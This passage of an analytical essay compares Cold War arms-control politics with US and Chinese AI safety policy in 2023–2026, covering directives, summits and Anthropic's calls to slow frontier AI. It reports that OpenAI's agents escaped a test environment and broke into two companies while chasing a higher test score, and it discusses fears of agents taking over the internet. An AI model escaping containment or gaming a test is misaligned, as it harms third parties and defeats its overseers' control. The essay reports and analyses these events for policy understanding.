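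Party control of the Senate explains even less. Democrats held 58 seats in 1979, so if every senator voted and every Democrat backed him, Carter needed only nine more votes. Republicans held 46 seats when the INF Treaty came up, so Reagan needed 21 on the same assumptions. Senators' views on arms control mattered more. Most Democrats in 1988 favored it and did not want to defeat a treaty they had long asked for. Carter faced Republicans who distrusted arms control, and hawks such as Jackson and Nunn in his own party.

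The effect of a president's reputation is hard to isolate because a hawkish president can usually count on doves in the other party as well as loyalists in his own. Reagan had an easier time than Carter over SALT II limits and the stored neutron warheads, although the restraint was similar, which suggests that the speaker mattered. But Reagan was also expanding the armed forces much faster than Carter had, so critics had more reason to feel safe.

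Soviet behavior is at least as plausible an explanation for these outcomes. Reagan was as hawkish in 1984 as in 1987 and made much the same argument, but he had no treaty until Gorbachev offered terms that the Senate could easily accept. Bush acted five weeks after the coup failed, when few Americans still feared a Soviet attack. Carter asked Moscow for restraint while it was deploying new missiles aimed at Europe, and senators could, without doubting his character, think this was a bad time to hold back.

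Two episodes outside the table help a little to distinguish the explanations. Ford, a Republican, was negotiating with Moscow in 1976 when Reagan challenged him for the party's nomination. Ford stopped using the word "détente," replaced it with "peace through strength," and let the arms talks stall. Belonging to the more hawkish party was evidently not enough to keep the talks going when the Soviet Union was gaining influence in Africa. Twenty years later, under Bill Clinton, the Senate voted 87 to 4 to approve START II, which promised further cuts in long-range weapons. The vote suggests that a Democrat could win broad support for arms control when Russia was friendly, though Republicans also had good reason to support a treaty that George H. W. Bush had negotiated.

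Six decisions by five presidents are too few to settle the question. If we classify each decision only by whether the president was a hawk, whether the rival was becoming friendlier, whether the president's party held the Senate and whether he offered large compensation, there are 16 possible combinations, and six decisions can cover at most six. The most useful case would be a hawk who offered a serious concession to a rival that was becoming more dangerous, and none of these presidents fits that description.

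The survey experiments on hawks and doves make it more likely that Reagan's record protected him somewhat. They can't show how he would have fared with the INF Treaty if Leonid Brezhnev had still led the Soviet Union in 1987, and I suspect Reagan would have had no treaty to defend.

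## How governments have tied AI safety to winning

Governments that talk about AI safety have argued that it helps a country win. They have usually had less restraint to defend than the presidents who cut nuclear weapons, because they have seldom asked their own companies or armed forces to hold back.

That argument combines three claims: people adopt AI systems sooner when they trust them, safety work protects a country's lead from theft and sabotage, and a reputation for safety attracts allies. A government can make any of these claims without slowing anything down, so the question for each official text is whether it required anyone to hold back.

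### Biden and the railway argument

In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests to the government. A year later he tied safety more closely to competition in the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024). He told national security agencies to adopt AI quickly and described testing as essential "to preserving United States AI leadership."

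Jake Sullivan, his national security adviser, presented the memorandum to military officers the same day. Sullivan (2024), in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, warned them that the country could have the best AI models and still lose to a rival that deployed its own sooner. He then argued that trustworthy systems would "enable us to move faster, not slow us down," a point he called a little counterintuitive. He reasoned that people are cautious when they are uncertain. An officer who doesn't know when a system might fail will hesitate to use it. Sullivan compared this to the early railroads, where safety standards let trains run faster.

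A framework issued alongside the memorandum banned certain government uses of AI, including any system that would automate the deployment of nuclear weapons (PBS News, *New AI rules for national security agencies balance tech's promise*). It also regulated high-impact uses and those affecting federal employees (Arms Control Association, *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*). Agencies could waive the safeguards if their chief AI officer agreed in writing and reviewed the waiver every year (Breaking Defense, 2024).

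Biden asked much less of companies. In the memorandum, he told the AI Safety Institute, a small testing body in the Commerce Department, to examine at least two frontier models before their release, but only if the developers cooperated. He signed it 12 days before the election that returned Donald Trump to office. AIP, an association of physics societies, pointed out that most of its deadlines fell after Biden's term ended. That left Trump to decide how much of it to carry out.

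In November 2024, Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also affirmed the need to address the risks of AI and improve international cooperation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Responsible AI in Nuclear Domain* (2025). American policy had required human control of nuclear decisions since at least 2022, and neither government had announced any plan to give up that control. Biden therefore conceded almost nothing by making the statement, though it may have reassured each side about the other.

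### Vance sets winning against safety

Trump revoked Biden's 2023 AI order on his first day back in office. David Sacks, his AI adviser, said it had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same," according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Hawks in the nuclear age had made the same complaint about one-sided restraint.

In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025) but by building power plants and chip factories. He said at the start of the speech that he had come to talk about opportunity instead of safety (*JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). He later allowed that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window," a qualification that *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges,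 2025) quotes approvingly.

Vance rejected Sullivan's argument about speed but kept the other two aims. He promised to protect American AI and chips from theft, according to The American Bazaar, and to make the United States the "partner of choice" for other countries, according to Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025). In his account, the quality of American technology would attract allies, and safety testing had little to do with it. Associated Press (2025) reported that the United States did not join the more than 60 nations that signed a joint statement on AI at the summit.

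### From "safety" to "security" and "standards"

Three days after Vance's speech, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government also narrowed the institute's focus to dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and said the institute would not work on bias or free speech.

The United States followed in June. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the American institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In it, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used in the name of national security. But the center kept much of the institute's work, as a comparison of its tasks with those in Biden's memorandum shows.

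| Task | AI Safety Institute, 2024 | CAISI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers | Yes | Yes |
| Tests of whether models can act harmfully on their own | Yes | Not named |
| Risks to privacy and civil rights, including discrimination | Yes, as appropriate | Not named |
| Tests of rivals' AI systems, including for hidden backdoors | Not named | Yes |
| Resisting foreign regulation of American technology | Not named | Yes |

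Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group that favors AI safeguards, welcomed the continuation of the institute's core mission under another name. Carvao (2025) saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition. The table partly supports both views. CAISI kept the tests that were easiest to describe as national security, and Trump's party had already opposed most of the work that was dropped. The exception is the question of whether a model might act harmfully on its own, which is hard to dismiss as censorship. CAISI could still examine that question, because Lutnick gave his list of dangers only as examples.

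In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. It opens with the statement that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, according to the text reproduced in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025). Its headings include "Removing Red Tape and Onerous Regulation," but also investment in interpretability (working out how a model arrives at its answers), control and robustness. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reports that the plan recommended a program on these subjects under DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, along with guidelines and test sites for evaluating AI systems.

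These recommendations called for spending on safety research, but the plan could not provide the money. They also would not have made anyone delay a model. This kind of safety work is easy to reconcile with a race, because a government can pay for research on controlling AI while its companies build as fast as they can.

### China's pairing of development and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security," so Chinese officials did not have to choose between the two. They usually pair *anquan* with development. In October 2023, Xi announced a proposal on AI governance that called for equal emphasis on development and *anquan*. This pairing lets officials support both new rules and faster growth.

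In July 2025, three days after the White House published its plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed an international organization for cooperation on AI. China also published a plan for global governance of AI that offered to help poorer countries develop it. This was China's version of the claim about allies, and Beijing could make it without asking its companies to slow down.

Since August 2023, China has required companies to complete a security assessment before offering many AI services to the public, a restraint that Washington has not imposed. The rules are largely about political content. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that the Chinese government added the danger of losing control of AI to its safety framework in September 2026, and that officials have since announced plans for a broader law.

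China's domestic plans also fit poorly with the American picture of a race. Transformer found no mention of human-level AI or superintelligence in the government's AI+ Initiative, which is mostly about spreading existing AI through industry. In its latest five-year plan, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. If these documents reflect Beijing's real priorities, an American pause in frontier AI development would give China less of an advantage than American hawks suppose. But it is hard to tell from official plans what Chinese companies or the military would do if the United States slowed down.

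### One lead, two conclusions

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, weeks after Anthropic revealed that its model Claude Mythos was very good at finding flaws in software. During the visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking." He said they would work on a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that Bessent thought the United States could hold this discussion because "we are in the lead." The researchers took this as a way to show that raising the subject was not a sign of weakness.

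Bessent's remark is among the clearest examples in AI of presenting cooperation as strength, but he gave nothing up. The Chinese foreign ministry said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, and Trump said they had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails." Neither leader promised to build, test or deploy AI more slowly. Biden's government had already held one such meeting in Geneva in May 2024, and Fudan's researchers note that the second round never took place after Trump returned to office. The 2026 agreement mainly revived a lapsed dialogue, and the two presidents discussed the subject again later that year.

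The claim to a comfortable lead was also open to dispute, because the size of the lead depended on the measure. The same researchers cite a Stanford report that found the best American model beat the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percent on a popular comparison of chatbots in March 2026. American private investment in AI, however, was about 23 times as large as China's.

A week after Bessent's interview, Trump instead cited the same lead as a reason against new AI oversight. He was due to sign an order letting the government examine powerful models before their release, and had invited technology executives to the ceremony. Binkley and O'Brien (2026), in *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*, report that he canceled the signing hours beforehand. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to get in the way of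 that lead. Mitchell (2026), in *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*, quotes him as saying the order "could have been a blocker."

In Bessent's account, the lead made it safe to talk, while Trump treated it as something a safety measure might erode. Someone who fears that even a month's delay could erase the lead will see protecting it as a reason to reject such measures.

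### The June 2026 directives

Trump signed the order on June 2 after all. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, describes it as nearly identical to the shelved draft. An important difference was the government's early access to a model, which fell from 90 days in earlier drafts to 30 in the signed order (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026). Some industry officials had wanted only 14 days (BGR Group, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026).

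The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) credits America's lead partly to its refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation." It tells the National Security Agency to decide which models have cyber capabilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models." Developers can then choose to share those models with the government for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order rules out using this arrangement to create a compulsory license, so the restraint it asks of companies is small and voluntary. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* calls this a middle ground and notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had already submitted models to CAISI for testing.

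Three days later, Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with his own. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, but requires the systems they adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable." Steerable means people can shape a system's internal behavior towards chosen objectives, and controllable means they can monitor what it does and correct it. Researchers who worry about AI escaping human control want much the same things.

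The June memorandum also limited the restraint that companies could impose on the government. In February, Anthropic insisted that the Defense Department not use its Claude model to run autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by declaring the company a "supply chain risk" (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or substantially alter an AI system the military depends on without the government's approval, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy.

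Trump's memorandum canceled Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance," which appears to include the 2024 framework. Officials had 90 days to write new rules for national security uses of AI. The published text does not repeat the framework's ban on automating nuclear weapons, although the commitment Biden made with Xi did not depend on that framework.

Readers drew different conclusions from the memorandum. Klare saw both June directives as a more cautious turn. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a move from careful governance to putting speed first. A harsher response from the privacy group EPIC, *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. Klare compared the directives with Trump's own 2025 policy, while the other two mostly compared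 the memorandum with Biden's.

### Does safety speed up adoption?

Sullivan's claim is plausible, but he supported it with an analogy to railroads, where better brakes let trains run faster because drivers could count on stopping. A safety test of an AI model is less like a brake if it only delays the model's release and gives users no information they can act on.

Government testing saves a user time only if it shortens the user's own checks by more than it delays the model's release. In a hypothetical case, a government test delays a model by 30 days, and an agency normally spends 90 days on its own checks. If the test results cut those checks to 40 days, the agency can use the model after 70 days instead of 90. If they cut the checks only to 70 days, the agency waits 100 days. A business that would have started using the model on the day of its release waits 30 days longer.

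This suggests that Sullivan's argument works best for cautious users, such as the armed forces, but badly for everyone else. It also explains why developers might resist a test that the Pentagon would welcome. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Binkley and O'Brien that testing the most capable models was reasonable but could come at "a potential very large cost to innovation and speed."

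The record since 2024 has not settled whether Biden's rules slowed or sped up AI adoption. The White House's fact sheet for Trump's memorandum, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), claims that the rules had "burdened American AI adoption," while Sullivan had predicted that they would help it. Neither side gave figures on how quickly agencies took up AI. The best evidence for Sullivan's view is indirect. Trump's officials wanted speed above all and had good reason to drop useless requirements, yet they kept testing, evaluation and verification in their own memorandum.

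### Does safety protect the lead?

Both administrations made this claim, and it has the best evidence. Biden's memorandum warned that foreign states would try to take American AI by espionage and other means, and Sullivan said countering such threats would become a top intelligence priority. In spring 2026, a White House memorandum accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale campaigns" of distillation (training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one). Trump's June memorandum offered companies help preventing this, as well as joint security research and vetting of staff.

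Much of this work is ordinary security, which a company can do without making its models any safer or showing any restraint in building them. A model that misleads its users will still mislead them, however well the company guards it.

A company's limits on who may use a model can serve as both protection and restraint. According to Klare, Anthropic and the Trump administration at first restricted access to Mythos because criminals or hostile governments could have used it to break into computer systems. This was restraint, since Anthropic could have earned money by releasing the model widely. But the restriction gave China nothing it wanted. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee, an expert on the Chinese economy, writes that Beijing feared being denied such tools while its telecom networks and infrastructure remained exposed to them.

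Restraint of this kind should be easy to defend at home, because hawks have no concession to attack. It also gives the rival a reason to negotiate. Lee thinks fear of Mythos gave China an incentive to support a protocol on misuse and cyberattacks. This fits Bessent's view that the American lead had brought Beijing into talks. But the advantage may not last long. Klare notes that AI experts expected other companies, including Chinese ones, to have similar capabilities soon.

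### Does safety win allies?

Biden's memorandum called America's allies a significant advantage over its competitors, and Sullivan argued that the country could not lead the world if people did not trust its systems. He could cite a declaration on responsible military use of AI that more than 50 countries had endorsed and a United Nations resolution on AI that passed unanimously.

These are signs of agreement, but signing a declaration requires little of a government. Support for safety also does not reliably separate America's allies from its rivals. China co-sponsored the United Nations resolution, and in Paris in 2025 it signed the joint statement that the United States and Britain, one of the closest American allies, refused to sign.

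The models people choose to use are a harder test of Sullivan's argument, and they support it less. Fudan's researchers, who have reason to stress Chinese success, report that developers around the world increasingly prefer Chinese open models because they perform well and are free or cheap. Yet Thorbecke, writing about Chinese developers, cites an analysis of 857 model releases up to September 2026, which found that only 3.6 percent came with a published safety report. If trust in safety were decisive, more of these developers would presumably have published one. Tencent and several other Chinese companies have recently begun to do more, so buyers may be starting to care about safety. Governments choosing a system for their armed forces probably care more than a programmer choosing a free model.

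Some steps the United States took to protect its lead may also have lost it goodwill. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China pulled Japan and the Netherlands into the contest against their will. Both countries kept resisting parts of the policy.

### Does talk of a race crowd out restraint?

Critics object that officials who justify safety as a way to win will abandon any safety measure that seems to slow the country down. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that the race framing "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement." The Cairo Review argues that American policy towards China has prevented an international safety regime, since no set of rules could work globally without China's government and companies.

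Trump's canceled ceremony is the clearest support for this objection. He cited the lead over China as his reason, and the order he eventually signed allowed a third as much time for early access. But industry had been lobbying for a shorter period, and his officials were divided. Trump might have made the same change for the sake of jobs or company profits and described it differently.

Companies have used this language too. Transformer reports that when California considered a bill in 2024 to require safety tests of powerful models, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI." Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, though his main public objection was that it singled out the largest models and might give people a false sense of security.

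The language may also weaken people on the other side who want restraint. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the first line of the American plan, about racing for global dominance, made it very hard to argue for guardrails in China. Samm Sacks, an American researcher who was there, described the exchange to Transformer. It is a single anecdote, but it fits a problem that nuclear-age leaders also faced, which is that hawks in a rival country can quote language meant to reassure hawks at home.

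Defenders of the language reply that safety work would have lost its funding without it. Trump took office promising to undo Biden's rules, and his vice president mocked safety talk in front of world leaders. An institute with "safety" in its name looked like an obvious target, but it survived as CAISI, and the pre-release tests that began under Biden continued, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains. Safety advocates have also adopted the language. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which welcomed the renamed center, promotes interpretability research by arguing that unpredictable AI in defense systems is a national security risk.

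The record under Trump supports both sides. The voluntary tests and the research on control continued, while the compulsory reporting that Biden ordered in 2023 did not. Talk of winning seems to have protected work that takes developers little time, but not the rest. We can't tell how much of the surviving work it saved, because Congress and some companies also supported testing for their own reasons.

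Events may have mattered more than either side acknowledges. Trump's officials were already talking about a race in 2025, when they assigned CAISI to run voluntary tests. But the push for a formal system of early access to frontier models followed the alarm over Mythos in April 2026, when Bessent and the chairman of the Federal Reserve called Wall Street's leaders to an urgent meeting about what such a model could do to their banks.

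## The call to slow frontier AI and the Trump–Xi agreements

In the second half of 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies called for their industry to slow down, and the presidents of the United States and China announced agreements on AI at two summits. The companies' plan would have delayed work they wanted to do, and one critic called it a gift to China. Neither government has named any work that the presidents' agreements delayed, and American hawks seem to have criticized the agreements little.

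### From the July letter to the September essay

On July 21 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading advocate of fast AI development, said the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its training. He later said on a podcast that the industry might have to pace itself to give society time to prepare.

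A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The employees gave nothing up by signing, and neither did OpenAI when it endorsed the letter. The company said, in equally conditional terms, that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to slow it down (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

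The employees appealed to Washington because of what Axios called a prisoner's dilemma. A company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to those that don't, so each has a reason to press ahead even if all of them would prefer that everyone slow down. A government can solve this problem among its own companies by binding them all at once, but no authority can do the same for the United States and China.

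In the essay he published on September 12, Dario Amodei no longer made his call to slow AI conditional. "We must slow the pace," he wrote, giving two reasons. First, AI had begun to speed up the work of building better AI, which could outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Second, the break-in at Hugging Face worried him more than it did people who pointed to how little damage it caused. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm of agents with stronger abilities and the same disregard for instructions could be capable of taking over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

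He had thought a pause made little sense when campaigners proposed one in 2023. The models of that time were too weak to deceive people or carry out attacks, so researchers would have had little to study. By 2026 researchers had plenty to study, and he thought one or two extra years of work could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei wanted to slow improvements in what AI models can do without stopping companies from training them. Companies would take longer to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Anthropic promised to let such evaluators in without waiting for anyone else. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. They would need the government's help because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian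 ones, as far as they could verify it.

### How China limits the slowdown

According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei holds that companies in democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party. He agreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead would put the United States and the world in grave danger.

Suppose American companies are *L* months ahead of Chinese developers, and a slowdown delays them by *D* months in reaching some level of ability. If Chinese developers are also delayed by *S* months, the Americans still get there first only if *D* is less than *L* + *S*. With a hypothetical lead of eight months and no delay in China, the slowdown has to stay under eight months. Amodei hoped for one or two years. With the same lead, the Americans would stay ahead after a one-year slowdown only if Chinese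 developers were delayed by more than four months, and after a two-year slowdown only if they were delayed by more than 16.

Chip controls could delay China without its consent. In the November essay, Amodei wanted Washington to maintain them while it talked to Beijing. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei also backed three chip bills, known as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. As of December 3, Congress was considering stricter chip controls in its annual defense bill, according to The Washington Sun.

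A rule the American government announced on November 16 shows one way such controls could work. Chinese companies had been using Nvidia's chips in data centers outside China, so they didn't have to import them. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies now need a license for the most advanced chips. To take an invented example, if losing this access made a Chinese company take 12 months over each major model instead of six, the delay would leave a good deal of room for an American slowdown. The real effect could be much smaller if Chinese companies found other chips or ways around the rule.

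The same controls may make the last step of Amodei's plan harder. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. An American slowdown that never exceeds the American lead is designed to keep China there. Anthropic is more hopeful, arguing in a post about two possible futures for 2028 that safety talks with China were most likely to succeed if the United States had first protected its advantage in computing power.

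Both could be right if Washington were willing to trade away some of that advantage. Salib would use the threat of throttling China to get a deal that binds both countries. Amodei would keep the controls during the talks, so China would gain little beyond a safer world and a somewhat slower rival. Relaxing the controls would be a concession that hawks could see and count, and it would leave Washington less room to slow down.

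### What Anthropic held back

On November 30 Amodei published Part 2, which turned the plan into an outline for a law. He proposed risk assessments, outside tests and audits, evaluators inside every frontier company, a speed limit on the use of AI to build AI, and a way for the government to block training that looked too risky. He still opposed stopping altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

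The speed limit is a waiting period before a company can use a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic adopted one of 14 days for itself. Anthropic also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks.

Research can continue during the waiting period because engineers can keep working with the older model. The resulting delay depends on how much faster the new model would have made them. If it would have doubled their speed, 90 days of work with the old model could have taken 45 days with the new one, so a 90-day wait sets the company back 45 days. On the same assumption, a 60-day wait sets it back 30 days, and Anthropic's own 14-day wait sets it back seven. A company that produced three new models a year would lose 21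 days a year under Anthropic's rule and between 90 and 135 under the proposed law. If China kept its normal pace, the proposed law would use up an eight-month lead in about two to three years.

This explains why Anthropic wants stricter limits in law than it imposes on itself. A long wait would hurt it badly if its competitors did not wait too. The 14 days and the postponed training run are still real restraint, unlike anything in the July letter. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company would have been ready to train in November anyway.

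Investors didn't seem alarmed, as Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement. They may have thought the delay would cost little, or that the proposed law would help Anthropic, but one morning's share price is poor evidence for either.

### Support from competitors

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with the September essay within a day, and Microsoft's chief executive soon joined them, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Two days before the essay appeared, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had publicly opposed slowing down.

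If people trust advice more when it comes from an unlikely source, Altman's support should have counted for more than Amodei's, because Altman had pushed for speed. Amodei had warned about AI for years, and by his own account critics had long accused him of "doomerism." Elon Musk, who owns xAI, was a less surprising ally than Altman because he had signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause.

These endorsements have a weakness that a general's support for an arms treaty usually doesn't. The companies compete, and a slowdown that binds them all harms each much less than slowing alone would. Altman's support could therefore be sincere without showing that the slowdown was safe for the country. He was an unlikely source on the dangers of AI, but he had no particular authority on China, which was the subject on which critics attacked the plan.

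### A gift to China

Elliot Leavy attacked the plan in September, arguing that a country can win the AI race either by reaching superintelligence first or by producing the free, modifiable models that everyone else builds on. Leavy thought the plan threatened both. Amodei wanted inspectors inside companies, tests before release and an owner who could withdraw a dangerous model, but nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Leavy also disputed that America was ahead. People had downloaded Qwen, a Chinese open model, three billion times in six months, and developing countries were coming to depend on Chinese systems.

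Downloads measure popularity, and a free model that is good enough can be very popular without being the most capable. They are therefore little evidence of whether the United States can safely slow work at the frontier. Leavy's point about openness is stronger. A company could test an open model before releasing it, but rules that rely on recalling faulty models would be much harder on open developers than on companies like Anthropic, which run their models on their own servers.

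On the same day, the foreign-policy scholar Hal Brands gave the most direct reply to the charge that a slowdown would help China, in the American Enterprise Institute's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026). He thought that the United States could slow down and keep its lead, but that Washington would have to get serious about making China hold back as well, which Amodei had described as difficult. The institute is a conservative think tank, so this conditional support came from outside the usual circle of AI safety advocates.

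In November Amodei argued, in Mowshowitz's summary, that the United States had a big enough advantage to take reasonable precautions and had other ways of holding China back. This is the purest form of the strength argument in the AI debate. It depends on the United States having a large enough lead, which Leavy denied. Amodei had also made the argument harder to defend by agreeing that a Chinese lead would be very dangerous, because people who accept this may want to keep a wide margin of safety and not give up any of it by slowing down.

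### Race claims asserted rather than shown

Bauschard criticized the plan for the opposite reason. He agreed that the United States could not stop developing AI while China continued, but found the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated." One country might have the best model for difficult mathematics while the other put AI into more factories, schools and vehicles. Even with a better model, a country that wanted drones would still have to mine the minerals, build the factories and train the troops. He also cited estimates that the United States has more than ten times as many data centers as China. He asked which ability would let one country defeat the other, and how long the advantage would last.

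Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that advanced AI could escape human control while assuming that it would obey the Chinese government. But in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei expects Chinese projects to risk losing control, and adds that if they kept control, they could dominate democracies with AI-driven weapons. He considers both possibilities, though he doesn't show that either is likely.

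The objection about China's reaction is harder to answer. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI if it thought American companies were close to building human-level systems. If so, chip controls that widen the American lead would buy time for safety work but also increase the danger of war, because a larger lead could frighten Beijing into acting sooner.

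If Leavy is right about how much the lead matters, the United States has no room to slow down, but if Bauschard is right, it may have more room than Amodei allowed.

### Regulatory capture

Other critics cared less about China than about who was making the proposal. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agreed that competition for profit made AI more dangerous, but opposed letting the industry police itself. It pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was about to sell shares to the public. Part 2 partly addresses this objection, since Amodei asked Congress to set the rules, though Anthropic still wrote the first draft while in the lead.

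Axios reported in December that David Sacks, Trump's adviser, called the November plan "regulatory capture," a charge that Anthropic wants rules that would protect it from competitors. But in the plan, Amodei opposed any broad federal law that would stop states from passing stricter ones, and he wanted AI companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness. A company that only wanted protection would probably have asked for the opposite. The speed limit would also hold back whichever company had the best model to use for research.

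Amodei had promised in September that companies would not lose their commercial advantage in a coordinated slowdown. He meant to reassure them, but this would also keep the leading company ahead. A rich company could pay for audits and resident evaluators more easily than a new one could. The plan could be good for both safety and Anthropic, so Sacks would need to show more than that Anthropic might benefit.

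Mowshowitz supported most of the proposals but thought they did not go far enough. He believed that Anthropic was still racing to superintelligence and encouraging others to do the same, and that its safety standards were badly inadequate. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, an article in the conservative *National Review*, that Amodei's proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic." The September endorsements show that this is too sweeping, but it seems to describe the mood among Trump's allies.

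### Trump in September

On September 13, the day after Amodei's first essay, Trump wrote on social media that whoever wins AI, wins. Leavy took this as a reply to Amodei. Trump neither argued that the country was strong enough to slow down nor discussed the danger Amodei had described. Support from four of the most important people in the industry had not visibly swayed him.

Xi Jinping was due in Washington less than two weeks later, and expectations for the AI talks were low. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, noted that the two presidents had signed nothing on AI when they met in Beijing in May, and that the American chips licensed for sale to China were still not being shipped.

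On September 24 Trump said he would leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is." Mills (2026) reports in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that Trump named the Justice Department as the main guardrail. Prosecutors can punish a company after it breaks the law, but they don't examine models before release, so this was close to saying the country needed no new rules. Xi called publicly for AI to remain "under human control."

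By September 26 the two governments had announced a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported it as an agreement. But Jamieson Greer, the American trade representative, said the meeting had produced "no specific new AI developments," and Mills describes a promise to continue a dialogue and discuss how notification might work. Amodei applauded the channel in Part 2 and called it a hotline.

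Trump's government presented this as a gain rather than as holding back. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) begins with the words "Delivering for Americans." Xi's phrase let him appear the more responsible of the two leaders without naming any system that China would delay.

The White House also said the presidents had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence." On September 29 Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the new name, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). Researchers had used "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more capable than any human. Under the new usage it can mean any AI, so it is hard to tell whether a promise about super intelligence concerns a future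 danger or a program already in use.

The same day, Trump hosted the heads of the leading AI companies, and firms including Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists the accord's terms as company controls, internal and external audits, and board supervision. Trump called the accord "morally binding," according to webindia123's *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars* (2026), and the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

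The accord suggests that Amodei's campaign had some effect. Amodei wrote in November that the accord recommended steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators. Trump was willing to accept checks on what companies do, as long as they were voluntary and he could combine them with talk of winning, but he did not accept the part of the plan that would slow companies down.

### Shenzhen in November

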